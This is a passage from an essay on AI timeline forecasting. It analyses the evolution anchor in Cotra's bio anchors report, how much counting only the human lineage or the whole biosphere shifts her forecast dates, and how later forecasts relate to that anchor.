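The choice matters less in a forecast that combines several anchors. Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent, and most of that weight already falls on dates later than her median, so a larger total for the anchor would hardly change the median. Kokotajlo similarly replied to Sempere that raising the anchor by about six orders of magnitude would change Cotra's overall result only slightly.

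A smaller total could have more effect. At most, it would move ten percentage points of probability from after the median to before it, making the new median the date by which she had originally put the chance at 40 percent. Her 10th percentile was about 2032 and her median about 2052. If the probability rises steadily between these dates, it reaches 40 percent in about 2047, so counting only the lineage could bring the median forward by at most five years.

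The choice could affect the later dates more. Cotra's 75th percentile was around 2085, and by the same reasoning, moving the whole 10 percent to much earlier dates would bring it forward to about 2072.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) reduced the evolution anchor's weight to 3 percent in his best-guess version of Cotra's model. In that version, the choice of animals could bring the median forward by less than a year. He lowered the weight because gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and because engineers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into a system. Gradient descent is more efficient because it calculates how to adjust each connection instead of trying random changes.

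Hobbhahn's median was 2036, sixteen years before Cotra's, but the evolution anchor can explain little of that gap. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, a smaller model and a lower weight for the genome anchor. In December 2023 he said that even the most aggressive version of his forecast, with a median of about 2032, seemed too slow.

### Counting one saving twice

Anyone who counts only the human lineage already assumes that a programmer could save an enormous amount of computation by leaving out other animals. If they then subtract all the computation a programmer could save by avoiding natural selection's waste, they may subtract some of the same savings twice.

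Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but said they had little basis for choosing among these numbers. If the right number is 10, the whole-biosphere total falls from 6 × 10⁴² FLOP to 6 × 10³² FLOP. The middle lineage total falls from 2 × 10³⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶, which is less than the computation used to train Grok 4. By the lineage calculation, developers had already used enough computation by 2025 to train a transformative system.

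The mistake is easy to make because their list of savings includes removing selection on traits unrelated to intelligence but doesn't mention leaving out other animals. Most of that selection happened in animals outside the human lineage, so removing beetles, for example, saves much of the same computation as removing selection for better beetle wings.

One can avoid the mistake by splitting the total saving into two factors. Let w be the saving from simulating fewer kinds of animals and h the saving from simulating the remaining ones more efficiently. The requirement is then

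B / (w × h) = L / h

if w = B/L. With these totals, w is about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If the whole saving is ten orders, h can be only 3.5. A person who starts from L should therefore take off 3.5 orders, which again gives 6 × 10³² FLOP.

Some of the listed reductions in computation clearly belong in h. A programmer could avoid mutations already known to be lethal, or use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Shulman and Bostrom also think it plausible that testing an animal's abilities could take far less computation than running its brain for a natural lifespan. All of these would also reduce the computation needed to rerun the evolution of our own ancestors. Reducing population sizes is harder to classify, because most of the computation it removes from a whole-biosphere count comes from insects, which a lineage-only count already excludes.

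The other two numbers also limit which totals are consistent with them. If avoiding all of natural selection's waste saves only five orders of magnitude, the requirement is 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP, thirty times the middle lineage estimate, so the lineage total would not be enough. Taking 25 orders off the same biosphere total would leave 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a human brain performs in ten minutes by Cotra's estimate. A saving that large makes more sense with Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron models, which put the total as high as 3 × 10⁵¹.

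A forecast can count the same saving more than once. Hobbhahn reduced the anchor's weight because evolution is inefficient, so someone who has already lowered the total for that reason has less cause to lower the weight as well. Similarly, if a discount assumes the algorithms of 2026, also subtracting the improvements made between 2020 and 2026 would count that progress twice.

### What still rests on the anchor

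Cotra's report was once very influential. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which it was the second most common source people deferred to on AI timelines, after their own "inside view". But by 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt considered it less important than two years earlier, because people could extrapolate from actual progress in AI and had less need for a starting estimate from biology.

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that the choice of anchors made little difference to Cotra's forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a central one, based on the human brain and tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result. Alexander attributes most of her error to algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is about 200 percent, so she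 expected computation and algorithms together to improve 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold.

Twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 years at the faster one. That ten-year difference is about as large as the gap, at fivefold growth, between counting only the human lineage and counting the whole biosphere. But an error in the growth rate affects the date for every anchor, unlike counting the wrong animals, which affects only the evolution anchor.

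Alexander also gives the evolution total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is Erdil's energy-based estimate rather than Cotra's 10⁴¹. He says all animals other than nematodes are a rounding error, but most of the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count belong to insects. His conclusions would be the same with the correct numbers, because he thinks the anchor hardly matters.

Many newer forecasts start from what AI systems can already do and don't use estimates of animals' computation. The research organisation METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. If that length is now 16 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach a working month of about 170 hours in around 14 months. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, expected AI systems to start seriously improving themselves once they could handle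 tasks that take a few weeks to a few months. One weakness of these forecasts is that success on METR's tasks doesn't translate perfectly into success at real work.

Models based on computation still need an estimate of how much is enough. In *GATE*, users choose T, the amount of computation at which AI could perform essentially all tasks in the economy, and how far below T automation begins to spread. Between those points, the share of automated tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, adjusted for better algorithms. Someone who set T to an evolutionary total would have to decide which animals to count. Switching from the middle lineage estimate to the biosphere count with insects would raise both points by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

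*GATE* also mentions a median of 10³⁶ FLOP from Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023. This is close to the middle estimate for the human lineage, but it isn't evidence for counting only that lineage, because Davidson estimated the compute needed for training rather than adding up the computation in ancestors' brains.

The evolution anchor remains most useful for people who expect current AI methods to fail. According to Alexander, they are now the main group that still expects human-level AI after the 2040s. Measured task lengths won't persuade someone who thinks progress will stop before AI systems acquire some human ability. Karnofsky's argument might, because natural selection did produce that ability. But someone who doubts that engineers know which parts of intelligence matter has little reason to trust them to know which animals to leave out.
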